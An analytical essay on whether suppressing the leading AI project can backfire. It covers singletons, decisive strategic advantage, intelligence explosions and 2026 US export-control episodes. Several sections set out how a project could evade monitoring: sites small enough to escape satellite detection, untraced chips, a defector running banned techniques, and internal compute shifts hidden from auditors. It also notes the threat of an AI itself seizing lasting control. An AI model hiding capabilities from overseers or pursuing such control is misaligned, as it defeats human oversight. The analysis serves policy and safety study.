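# Can suppressing the leading AI project backfire?

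## The claim and the terms it uses

Several companies say they aim to build AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Some researchers think the first project to succeed could give lasting control of the world to the people who run it or to the AI itself. Anyone who fears that outcome has a reason to stop the project before it succeeds. A government might ban its work or sabotage its data centres, a competitor might hire away its best staff, and activists might turn the public against it. Such attempts can work, but they can also backfire. The feared outcome may still come about in a way that is harder to monitor, or the threatened project may rush to finish and skimp on safety.

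Benjamin Ross Hoffman makes this claim in *Paths to singleton*, a long essay on his blog whose first comments date from May 2016. Most of the essay describes how advanced AI might concentrate power in one agent or leave it spread among several. In a short passage in the middle, Hoffman names three possible effects of suppression and adds a warning. He wrote for readers who already knew the vocabulary, much of which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

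### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers use different thresholds for it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a survey of expert opinion by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, applies the word both to a system that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain and to one that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity.

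The best-known argument that such a system might arrive suddenly comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 passage reprinted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that outdid people at all intellectual work could therefore design a better machine, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". Good called this an intelligence explosion.

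*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of progress into months or less. AI systems that can do AI research act as extra researchers and produce better systems, which act as still more researchers. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these effects as a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. They cite estimates of *r*, based on historical data, of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If AI took over all the research, *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's pace would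 then take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on many conditions. The data are limited, and shortages of computing power or training data, tasks that resist automation, or the length of training runs could slow the process. Part of the loop is already running, though. METR, an independent evaluator, studied it inside one leading company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check the figure because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

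### Singletons

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) writes that this agency's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and the ability to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

The definition doesn't require AI. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code. If the code tells its followers to favour one another, and they can monitor compliance well enough, then once enough people have adopted it, the rest do better by joining. The code might then coordinate the whole world without a government. A singleton may also contain great variety, as a liberal state does, with inhabitants who pursue unrelated goals.

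Bostrom thinks a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could end arms races and solve other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves. If a singleton is bad, nobody is left to correct it. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, but a bad singleton has no such neighbours. With good enough surveillance and security technology, it might also last for ever. A person might therefore accept large risks to keep one from forming.

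Hoffman uses "singleton" more narrowly, to mean a single superintelligent agent that controls everything, and contrasts it with a "multipolar" outcome in which several agents each keep some resources. In a comment on the essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt asked where a world of closely cooperating agents belongs. Hoffman replied that the line is blurry and called this a major weakness of his scheme. The distinction matters for suppression because, on Bostrom's wider definition, a global regime strong enough to stop every dangerous project forever would come close to being a singleton itself. Some people who want to prevent a singleton may therefore be choosing between two kinds of singleton.

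### Decisive strategic advantage and the value of a few months

To become a singleton, a project that is ahead would also need what Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which amounts to a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans across all cognitive domains.) A project with this advantage could still choose not to use it.

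There is no clean historical example. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a session of an online reading group on *Superintelligence*, one participant proposed the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires by a few hundred men. Others answered that disease, hostage-taking and large numbers of local allies explained much of the Spanish success. Another candidate was the American monopoly on the atomic bomb after 1945. A sceptic doubted that a handful of bombs would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

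In an extended abstract on arms races and the intelligence explosion, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong gave an early reason to expect AI to do what the bomb did not. They worry most about the rate at which new capabilities appear. The direct use of AI in weapons worries them less, since a country with slightly worse drones can still deter an attack with its old nuclear missiles. But if a state gains a few months of sole access to advanced AI and uses them to start an intelligence explosion, its rivals may be many generations of technology behind until their own explosions begin, even though they trail by only those few months. Shulman and Armstrong think a gap that large is much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than any one generation of technology is to beat the one just before it.

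If a leader has spent three months advancing at ten times today's pace (the figure from Chan and colleagues), a rival three months behind it lacks progress that would take two and a half years at today's pace.

The shape of the growth curve matters as well as its speed. In the standard equation that Ord examines, capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself, dA/dt = kA^p. If *p* is 1, growth is exponential, and a rival that follows the same curve a fixed time *d* behind always has the same fraction of the leader's capability, e^(−kd). If *p* is above 1, that fraction keeps shrinking even though the delay stays the same. Ord therefore expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and to make a winner-take-all contest more likely. He also thinks growth would eventually stop following such a curve. Each round of improvement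 takes time, and the most extreme growth is possible only if that time falls rapidly towards zero.

To judge whether a leading project would be months ahead of its rivals, Shulman and Armstrong look at the first five nuclear powers, which tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps run from three to eight years, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it. A leader can therefore stay years ahead even when its secrets leak badly. However, five dates from one technology are limited evidence, and bombs need rare materials and large plants. According to the abstract, AI research needs only skilled people and computers, which could let rivals close the gap sooner.

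Others doubt that a decisive advantage would follow. The blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* argues that it is less likely if systems take months or years to go from human level to far beyond it, because several projects may then be speeding up at once with none of them far ahead. The essay adds that new weapons need physical experiments and have to fit into existing forces, and that a victim might still retaliate. In the *Superintelligence 7* discussion, Paul Christiano said that a very fast change in capabilities could give one group a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but that without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Amadori and colleagues describe a camp of experts who expect AI to replace much human labour but never to let one actor prevail over all the others.

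If that camp is right, there is no singleton to prevent, and suppression has drawbacks but no benefit. People may still attempt it if they believe otherwise. Chan and colleagues note that the mere prospect of a modest lead becoming decisive could push rivals to take or threaten preemptive action.

### Where suppression enters Hoffman's framework

Hoffman compares predicting the future of AI to predicting what will happen to a burning building. The prediction has to account for the firefighters, and knowing what would happen without them helps predict what they will do. He likewise starts with a world in which nobody looks ahead, then adds foresight in two steps.

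In a world without foresight, every agent does what benefits it most in the short run. AI projects improve their software, sell or rent out their systems, attract researchers through prestige, and perhaps seize other people's computers. One project might suddenly pull ahead of the others after a brilliant insight or a windfall of money, hardware or data. Hoffman sees three possibilities: a singleton may be infeasible or too expensive, it may arise by default without anyone setting out to create it, or it may be feasible only with an extraordinary effort that short-run incentives would never justify.

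Hoffman next considers what he calls nonsocial foresight. An agent (a government, a company with cash to spare or a very rich individual) studies this default course of events and spends resources to change it, while still assuming that everyone else will keep following short-run incentives. If a singleton is infeasible, the agent has nothing special to do. If one is feasible only with an extraordinary investment, the agent may make it. If a singleton is coming by default, the agent may speed up a project of its own, spy on the leader and copy its work, persuade the leader to adopt the agent's goals, or suppress it. Hoffman uses "suppression" for both general barriers, such as better cybersecurity that closes off a way of seizing power, and attacks on one identified project.

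Under social foresight, agents expect each other to plan too. They may enter an arms race, because each now sees a choice between winning everything and getting nothing, and the possibility of a secret project makes the race worse. They may also unite against whichever project is leading. Hoffman lists this coordinated suppression among the forces that keep power divided, provided the others detect the leader early enough to act.

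The list of effects falls under nonsocial foresight. A suppressor who reasons this way does not consider how the project's managers will react once they realise that somebody is trying to stop them, and much of the danger comes from that reaction.

### Three effects and a warning

According to Hoffman, suppressing a likely singleton could have any of these results:

1. A fast route to a singleton closes because opponents can easily block it, and a nominally slower one, which they find harder to detect or stop, becomes the fastest route available.
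2. The same process still produces a singleton, but later.
3. Other projects make up enough of the leader's lead that no singleton forms.

He adds that attempts which fail at first could cause the affected project to "rush ahead, neglecting safety measures".

The third result is what the suppressor wanted. Hoffman lists it alongside the other two without giving probabilities or suggesting that it is rare. His list therefore supports the claim that suppression can backfire, but not the stronger claim that it must or usually does. Bostrom was just as cautious a decade earlier. He wrote in parentheses that trying to prevent a singleton could in some situations be "costly and risky", but he also allowed that "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

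Not all the bad results count as backfiring. Delay is a failure for someone who wanted to prevent a singleton altogether, but not for someone who wanted more time for safety research. Pushing the leader onto a hidden route can be worse than leaving it alone, because opponents can no longer see the project they hoped to influence. The rush is worse for a different reason, which is that a singleton may still form and the AI behind it is more likely to be unsafe. A single attack might also have several of these effects at once, for instance by delaying the leader by half a year, letting two rivals catch up and frightening all three into cutting corners. A would-be suppressor needs to know how likely each result is in the case at hand, compared with doing nothing.

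### What Hoffman takes for granted

Hoffman's framework rests on assumptions that he states but does not defend. He assumes that someone will eventually build AI agents smarter than humans, with no limit in principle to how smart they can be. These agents will behave as though they were maximising a utility function, which is a consistent ranking of outcomes. Whatever that function is, and it could be anything, they will try to gather resources and remove threats. He also assumes that more intelligence brings more power to shape the world. Agents that share a utility function will coordinate so well that they count as one, and any intelligence without such a function is either irrelevant or a tool for those that have one. Finally, he assumes that a singleton, once established, is stable, and that only the fastest feasible route to one matters. Cotton-Barratt challenged that last phrasing,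 arguing that blocking a route makes slower ones relevant again.

The argument about suppression depends on only some of this. It requires the link between intelligence and power, because without it no project could dominate the rest, but it doesn't require utility functions. A project moves to a hidden route only if one exists and somebody is willing to take it, and it rushes only if its managers can trade safety for speed. Both conditions could hold for a company or a ministry full of ordinary people.

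Safety is outside the essay's stated scope, which may be why the warning about rushing is only one sentence long and unexplained. Hoffman calls the essay a first attempt and writes, "This is not an empirical investigation." He wanted to build intuitions about which observations would be evidence for which outcome, and he did not test any of the effects he lists against a real case.

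## What counts as suppression and who counts as the leader

Hoffman grouped better cybersecurity with the sabotage of a single laboratory. The two need separate names because a barrier that every project faces may leave the projects' ranking unchanged, while an attack on one project sets it back relative to its rivals. Targeted suppression is action meant to stop or slow one identified project, by legal or illegal means. A general restriction is a rule or barrier that applies equally to every project.

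*Paths to singleton* also describes things a worried outsider could do that don't count as suppression. A spy who copies the leader's algorithms speeds up a rival without slowing the leader. Persuasion changes what the leader builds, and Hoffman's example is the effort to interest AI researchers in safety. An outsider who spends a fortune on its own project is competing with the leader.

Refusing to help a rival is usually competition too, though it can come close to sabotage. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its use for AI research. Goldman (2026) reported a day after the launch that the company had walked back the policy. According to *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the aim was to keep competitors from using the model to speed up their own research. A hidden limit is worse than an open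 refusal because a researcher who unknowingly relies on an impaired model may lose time, whereas an open refusal only denies competitors a tool they never had.

### Hard cases

Whether an action is suppression depends on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely see. One rough test is whether the action would still be worth taking if it didn't harm the target.

Hoffman counts "poaching" top researchers as a legal form of sabotage, but it often isn't sabotage if the test is whether the company would do the same thing without hurting its rival. A company that hires a rival's best engineer because it needs an engineer would make the same offer even if the rival could replace her the next day. But if it pays her far more than her work is worth to it and gives her little to do, it is paying to keep her from working for the rival. Most real offers probably mix the two motives.

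Whether a lawsuit counts as suppression also depends on its purpose. A novelist who sues a developer for using her books is not engaged in suppression, because she wants payment and the developer can pay and carry on. If a competitor funds the same suit hoping the court will order the developer to stop training, that is suppression. A government that sues under a law covering everyone is enforcing a general restriction, unless it singles out one of several offenders because it wants that project to fall behind.

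A cyberattack counts as suppression if the intruders corrupt the training data or wipe the machines, and as espionage if they only copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The victim may not know for some time which kind of attack it faces, and may prepare for the worse one.

A strike on a data centre is a clear case of suppression if the attacker wants to halt a particular AI project. But data centres have many tenants, and a project may not depend on a single site. Anthropic sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a strike on one of those companies' sites would hurt many other customers and might leave Anthropic able to work elsewhere. In a war, an enemy might also bomb a site for its military uses and slow an AI project by accident.

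A treaty that binds every developer is a general restriction, but real rules seldom apply to everyone, and some apply only to the leading developers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes the "covered frontier models" in a new US framework as those that match or exceed today's most advanced systems. The threshold moves with the frontier, so a developer well behind it has nothing to comply with. The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) describes it as built around voluntary cooperation with developers, not with laboratories in adversary countries. Such a rule treats the leading American companies alike but may still slow them relative to everyone else.

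Forcing a project to withdraw a product is harder to classify, because the project loses income from sales but can go on training its next model. It is suppression if the aim is to slow the project, but product regulation if the aim is only to keep a dangerous tool away from criminals, however much it harms the project.

Whether an action counts as suppression depends on its purpose, but the target may misjudge that purpose. Managers who wrongly believe that a government wants to destroy their project may react just as they would if it were true. So actions that don't meet the definition can still be evidence about how suppression works.

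### Can anyone tell who is leading?

Hoffman makes targeted attacks conditional on the leading project being "identifiable in advance". The leading project is by definition the one that would reach superintelligence first if nobody interfered, so no test of today's models can settle which one it is. A project's current rank, money, computing power and staff are some evidence.

Few companies could count as the leader. The Center for American Progress says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead. It also lists Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China, as developers of frontier models.

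A clear lead among the top three may last only weeks. According to the forum post on Fable 5, Anthropic had pulled clearly ahead with that model and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported a new record on a test of command-line work. On a test of software exploitation, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output.

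Public rankings also miss models that companies keep to themselves. Mowshowitz, in *The Once and Future Fable 4* (2026), quotes the commentator Andrew Curran as saying that the original Mythos finished training on 7 February. Anthropic announced it in April but at first judged models of that class too dangerous for general release, and did not release one to the public until June. Anyone who judged the race by publicly available models was therefore about four months out of date. Shulman and Armstrong feared that a lead of a few months could be decisive. In late June Curran reported that a still more capable version had finished training. Mowshowitz found this believable but cited no confirmation.

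The US government gets to see some AI models early, which a foreign ministry or a group of activists does not. OpenAI showed it GPT-5.6 before announcing the model, and by late June every large American developer except Meta had agreed to voluntary government review, according to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes. But even the US government may learn little from these reviews about a model that its developer doesn't plan to release.

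Hoffman points out, however, that a completely secret project cannot attract the best researchers through its reputation, because people have to know about a project to admire it. He expects this to matter less once AI does most of the research. He also notes that nobody can predict an algorithmic insight, since knowing what it is comes close to having it. A small project could therefore take the lead without warning.

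Mistakes about rank matter because an attack on the second-placed project makes the leader's position safer. If the gap between them is only a few weeks, even an attack on the right project that delays it by a month may put the second project in front, and the suppressor may like that project less. A suppressor that attacks the top three projects at once needs to know only which projects are near the front, but it has three opponents and still has to worry about the developers just behind them.

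### The US government's actions in 2026

The US government restricted leading AI developers several times in 2026. The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which effectively barred defence contractors from using its technology. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

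The Al Habtoor Research Centre reports that two federal courts were still considering the dispute in April. The designation limits who can use Anthropic's models, but not what Anthropic may train. It singled out Anthropic, apparently to punish the company or change its terms, and slowing its research was at most a side effect.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June had a wider reach. It followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), reported that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had called officials the night before to share its findings. Amazon's motive is unclear.

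The order placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from access, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. US law treats giving a foreigner access on American soil as an export to that person's home country, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for every customer. Its other models stayed on sale.

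At first the order looked like an attack on Anthropic alone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that less capable models the government had not restricted, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Then, in late June, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to show that Anthropic was not a special case. Outsiders could not check whether the policy treated companies equally, because the government had still not published its framework when Conner (2026) wrote *The Many Open Questions* in October.

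OpenAI had planned an open launch. Instead, its executives told WIRED, it gave officials a list of customers and received feedback on it (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, 2026). General customers waited 13 days, from the limited preview on 26 June to the broad release on 9 July. The request restricted early sales and use but did not limit what OpenAI could train.

The order against Anthropic comes closer to a limit on development, because the company uses its own models for research. Mowshowitz thought that losing Mythos 5 internally had probably slowed work on its successor briefly. The forum post reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Mythos sped up Anthropic's research 1.55 times, while employees informally guessed about four times. If every researcher had lost the model for the whole 19 days from 12 June to 1 July and had no other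 AI to use, the loss would have been about 7 days of progress by Greenblatt's estimate and about 14 by the employees'. The real loss was probably smaller, since staff could use the older Claude Opus 4.8, and WIRED reported in late June that only some employees were still barred.

The order may also have helped Anthropic's research. Curran argued that withdrawing a model from the public frees computers for development, and the policy analyst Dean Ball agreed that development might even go faster, but neither offered a measurement. There is no record of whether the order slowed Anthropic's research on balance.

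There is also no good evidence that rivals gained. Ball thought that fear of similar treatment had frozen new public releases across the American industry, which would have held back OpenAI's sales too. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, but this was a forecast made while they were still in force. The forum post claims that the government made the world less safe by slowing the most safety-minded laboratory relative to the others, an argument its author labels "low-confidence shower thoughts". If it is right, the order backfired by slowing the wrong project, but the post has no data on how far any competitor caught up.

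Anthropic responded publicly by adding safeguards. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests, and it promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for testing them. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. This episode is a poor test of whether threatened projects neglect safety, because Anthropic wanted the government's permission to sell and the extra safeguards helped it get that. Also, the filter protects against misuse by customers, so it is little evidence of how carefully the company trained its next model.

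Mowshowitz also warned that a company might keep its best model for internal use if releasing it could lead to a ban. In these two cases, the companies still wanted to sell. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the day after Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government had cleared it.

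## How closing one route can open a less visible one

If a company kept its best model private for fear of a ban, outsiders would know less about its progress. This would be a mild case of displacement, where a project, or progress in general, moves from a blocked route to another. Hoffman had a more serious case in mind, in which opponents block the fastest route to a singleton and somebody reaches it by a route the opponents were not watching.

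The argument has four premises:

1. There is more than one route to a singleton.
2. Opponents can block the route they can see.
3. Another route is harder to see or harder to stop.
4. That other route is still fast enough to win.

If opponents cannot block even the visible route, suppression fails and does not push work onto another route. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI has a route that is hidden or hard to stop, and how fast that route would be. The two questions are connected because whatever makes a project harder to find or stop usually slows it down.

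### When slower routes matter

Hoffman's rule in *Paths to singleton* is that only the fastest feasible route matters, because he thinks the first singleton would prevent any rival from forming.

In a comment of 26 May 2016, Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that this holds only for the fastest route that somebody will certainly complete. If nobody pursues a fast, feasible route, or somebody blocks it, the slower routes matter again. Hoffman conceded on 7 June that he had relied too much on the word "feasible" to convey his meaning. He had meant only that if one route is faster than another given the same resources, people can ignore the slower one unless something impedes the faster one.

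Sabotage that closes the fast route can open a slower, less visible one, so anyone who plans it has to study the slower routes first. This is difficult because few projects try those routes while the fast one stays open, so there is little evidence about how long they would take.

### An invented example

Suppose a project can take either of two routes to a singleton and succeeds unless opponents stop it. Route A takes 3 years, and opponents stop it with probability 0.8. Route B takes 5 years but is harder for opponents to detect, so they stop it with probability only 0.1.

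If a project's managers foresee the interference, the project starts on route B and succeeds in year 5 with probability 0.9. If they don't foresee it, the project starts on route A and succeeds in year 3 with probability 0.2. Otherwise opponents stop it in year 2, and it starts again on route B, where it can finish in year 7. The overall probability of finishing in year 7 is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

| What happens | Chance of a singleton by year 3 | By year 5 | By year 7 |
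|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes and the project takes A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Opponents interfere and B does not exist | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The project takes B from the start | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The project takes A, then B if stopped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |

Opponents' efforts against A cut the chance of a singleton to about 0.9 and gain them two to four years, but opponents who have never heard of B will think they have cut it to 0.2. If the project tries A and then B, the overall chance is 1 − *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities that opponents stop A and B. Making the block on A perfect lowers this only from 0.92 to 0.90, while raising the chance of stopping B from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it to 0.6. In this example, then, opponents should spend any additional money on finding B.

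Timing also matters if there is a rival. Suppose a second project, which nobody attacks, will finish in year 6. The first project beats it with probability 0.9 if it starts on B, but only 0.2 if it starts on A, because being stopped on A delays its finish to year 7. Opponents who announce their intentions early may therefore do worse than those who attack without warning, unless the announcement persuades the project to give up.

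The example favors the project by treating the two routes as independent. A raid on A might expose the people and equipment that B needs, or make opponents search harder. But it might also convince a government to spend far more on B than it otherwise would have. Historians still argue over whether Israel's 1981 bombing of the Osirak reactor had this effect on Iraq.

### How small a site outsiders can find

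Today's leading AI models are trained in large data centres, which are hard to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) put the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of AI computing power, at about 130 megawatts. They cite an estimate that only about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on such sites, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone.

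Smaller sites may be harder to find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into preventing the misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed to violate the agreement falls.

A site with 10,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and a site with 100 fits into a shipping container. Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller sites, since millions of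 ordinary commercial customers use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

These limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. If the builders try, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They warn that the 10,000 figure rests on one piece of open research. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

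Investigators can also look for a hidden project by counting chips. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could contain at most that many chips, and would probably contain far fewer, because the missing chips are likely to belong to many unrelated owners.

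A more hopeful estimate comes from AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2040* has the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project's team thinks the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because most are in giant data centres and the manufacturers' customer records would lead to the others. The remaining 1.5% would still be about 300,000 chips.

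A site with 10,000 H100s, at the edge of what satellites can reliably find, is already large enough to train a model like most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, provided its staff know how Anthropic did it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job gets perhaps 40% of that, so 10,000 of them would need about nine and a half months for 10²⁶ operations.

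### Falling compute needs

Reaching a given capability has been taking less computing power ("compute") as researchers find better methods. To estimate how fast this is happening, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from many tests into a single capability score *C*. They modelled it as *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is the number of operations used in training and *b* represents the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* by comparing small and large models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of the same generation share a training recipe. They credited better algorithms with any progress that the extra compute did not explain.

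On average, *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is very uncertain. The factor could be anything from 1 (no progress) to 50, depending on the Llama generation and the statistical error.

If the central estimate is right and continues to hold, the nine-and-a-half-month training run that needs 10,000 H100s today will need about 1,700 next year and fewer than 300 the year after. Satellites would probably miss a site of either size. If the factor is 50, about 200 chips would be enough after one year.

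Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

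Readers of the online forum LessWrong soon applied Anthropic's figures to hidden projects. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called them "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The plan in *AI 2040* makes research on algorithms public, on the assumption that inspectors will be watching every cluster big enough to use it. If much smaller clusters are enough, publication helps anyone who cheats. Vladimir Nesov answered that the disclosure covers most of Anthropic's models but perhaps not the strongest. He supposed that Fable 5 had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods have since become three times as efficient, in which case matching it would still take 10²⁶. His numbers are guesses, but he is right that inspectors need to know how much compute a dangerous capability takes, which nobody has measured.

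Cheaper training also doesn't give a hidden project a lead, because a rival with a thousand times the hardware can use the same methods. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, a project that never added a chip would gain about 0.3 points of capability a year from better algorithms, while the frontier has been gaining 0.55, so the project would fall further behind each year.

The danger therefore depends on whether the suppression is targeted or general. If opponents attack only one project, it still has to compete with rivals working in the open, whereas a hidden project has no open rivals under a general restriction that really does halt open work. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises this second worry about *AI 2040*. During the long pause, chips accumulate, along with a list of techniques that are known but banned as too dangerous. Forethought estimates that a single defector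 who secretly used those chips to run the banned techniques might have superintelligence within a week.

### Limits that miss the method

Progress can also shift to a technique that a rule doesn't measure, even if no one hides a facility. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that companies pace themselves by "pretraining loss", a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

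Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that the measure does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic is concerned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and to spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

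No company has yet worked under such a limit, so this is a forecast. It is plausible because the alternative technique already exists, every leading company uses it, and companies could shift more effort to it without needing to hide it.

### Research inside a known building

A company may also keep its computers in plain view and change what they do, which a satellite photograph would not show. Hoffman imagined a leading project that at some point stops trying to earn money and uses its AI only to improve the AI itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) illustrates how large such a shift might be with two made-up disclosures, one in which research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's compute and one in which it takes 20%.

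Outsiders currently learn about this mostly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside these labs, and proposes regular figures on how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. Even outside reviewers who are given access cannot share everything they see. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's assessment because, it said, the details could speed up other AI developers.

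Dean and Larsen think auditors could do better. In their scheme, a company logs every job its chips run, and auditors check the logs against other evidence. They argue that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but that extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough to catch a large shift towards research, but only if the company lets the auditors in, and a company that expects the audit to lead to an attack on its project has good reason to refuse.

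Secrecy of this kind protects a project less than a hidden site does. Opponents know where the computers are and can still cut the power or bomb the building, but they lose a way of knowing when to act.

Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, built a wider argument on that difficulty. He criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, but his points apply to anyone who wants to stop a project just in time.

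Arnold's main complaint is that governments watch the wrong things. Chips, data centres and total compute are easy to count, but a new algorithm, a new architecture or a way of learning from less data may matter as much and gives observers nothing similar to count. Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency has understood them. If the pace of progress doubled, a six-month-old report would miss a year of progress at the old rate. The work is also spread over many companies and sites, and Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models. A spy who gets close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal its methods, so the rival may treat the spying as a hostile act.

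A government might see a rival stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. It might also make the opposite mistake and miss a decisive breakthrough.

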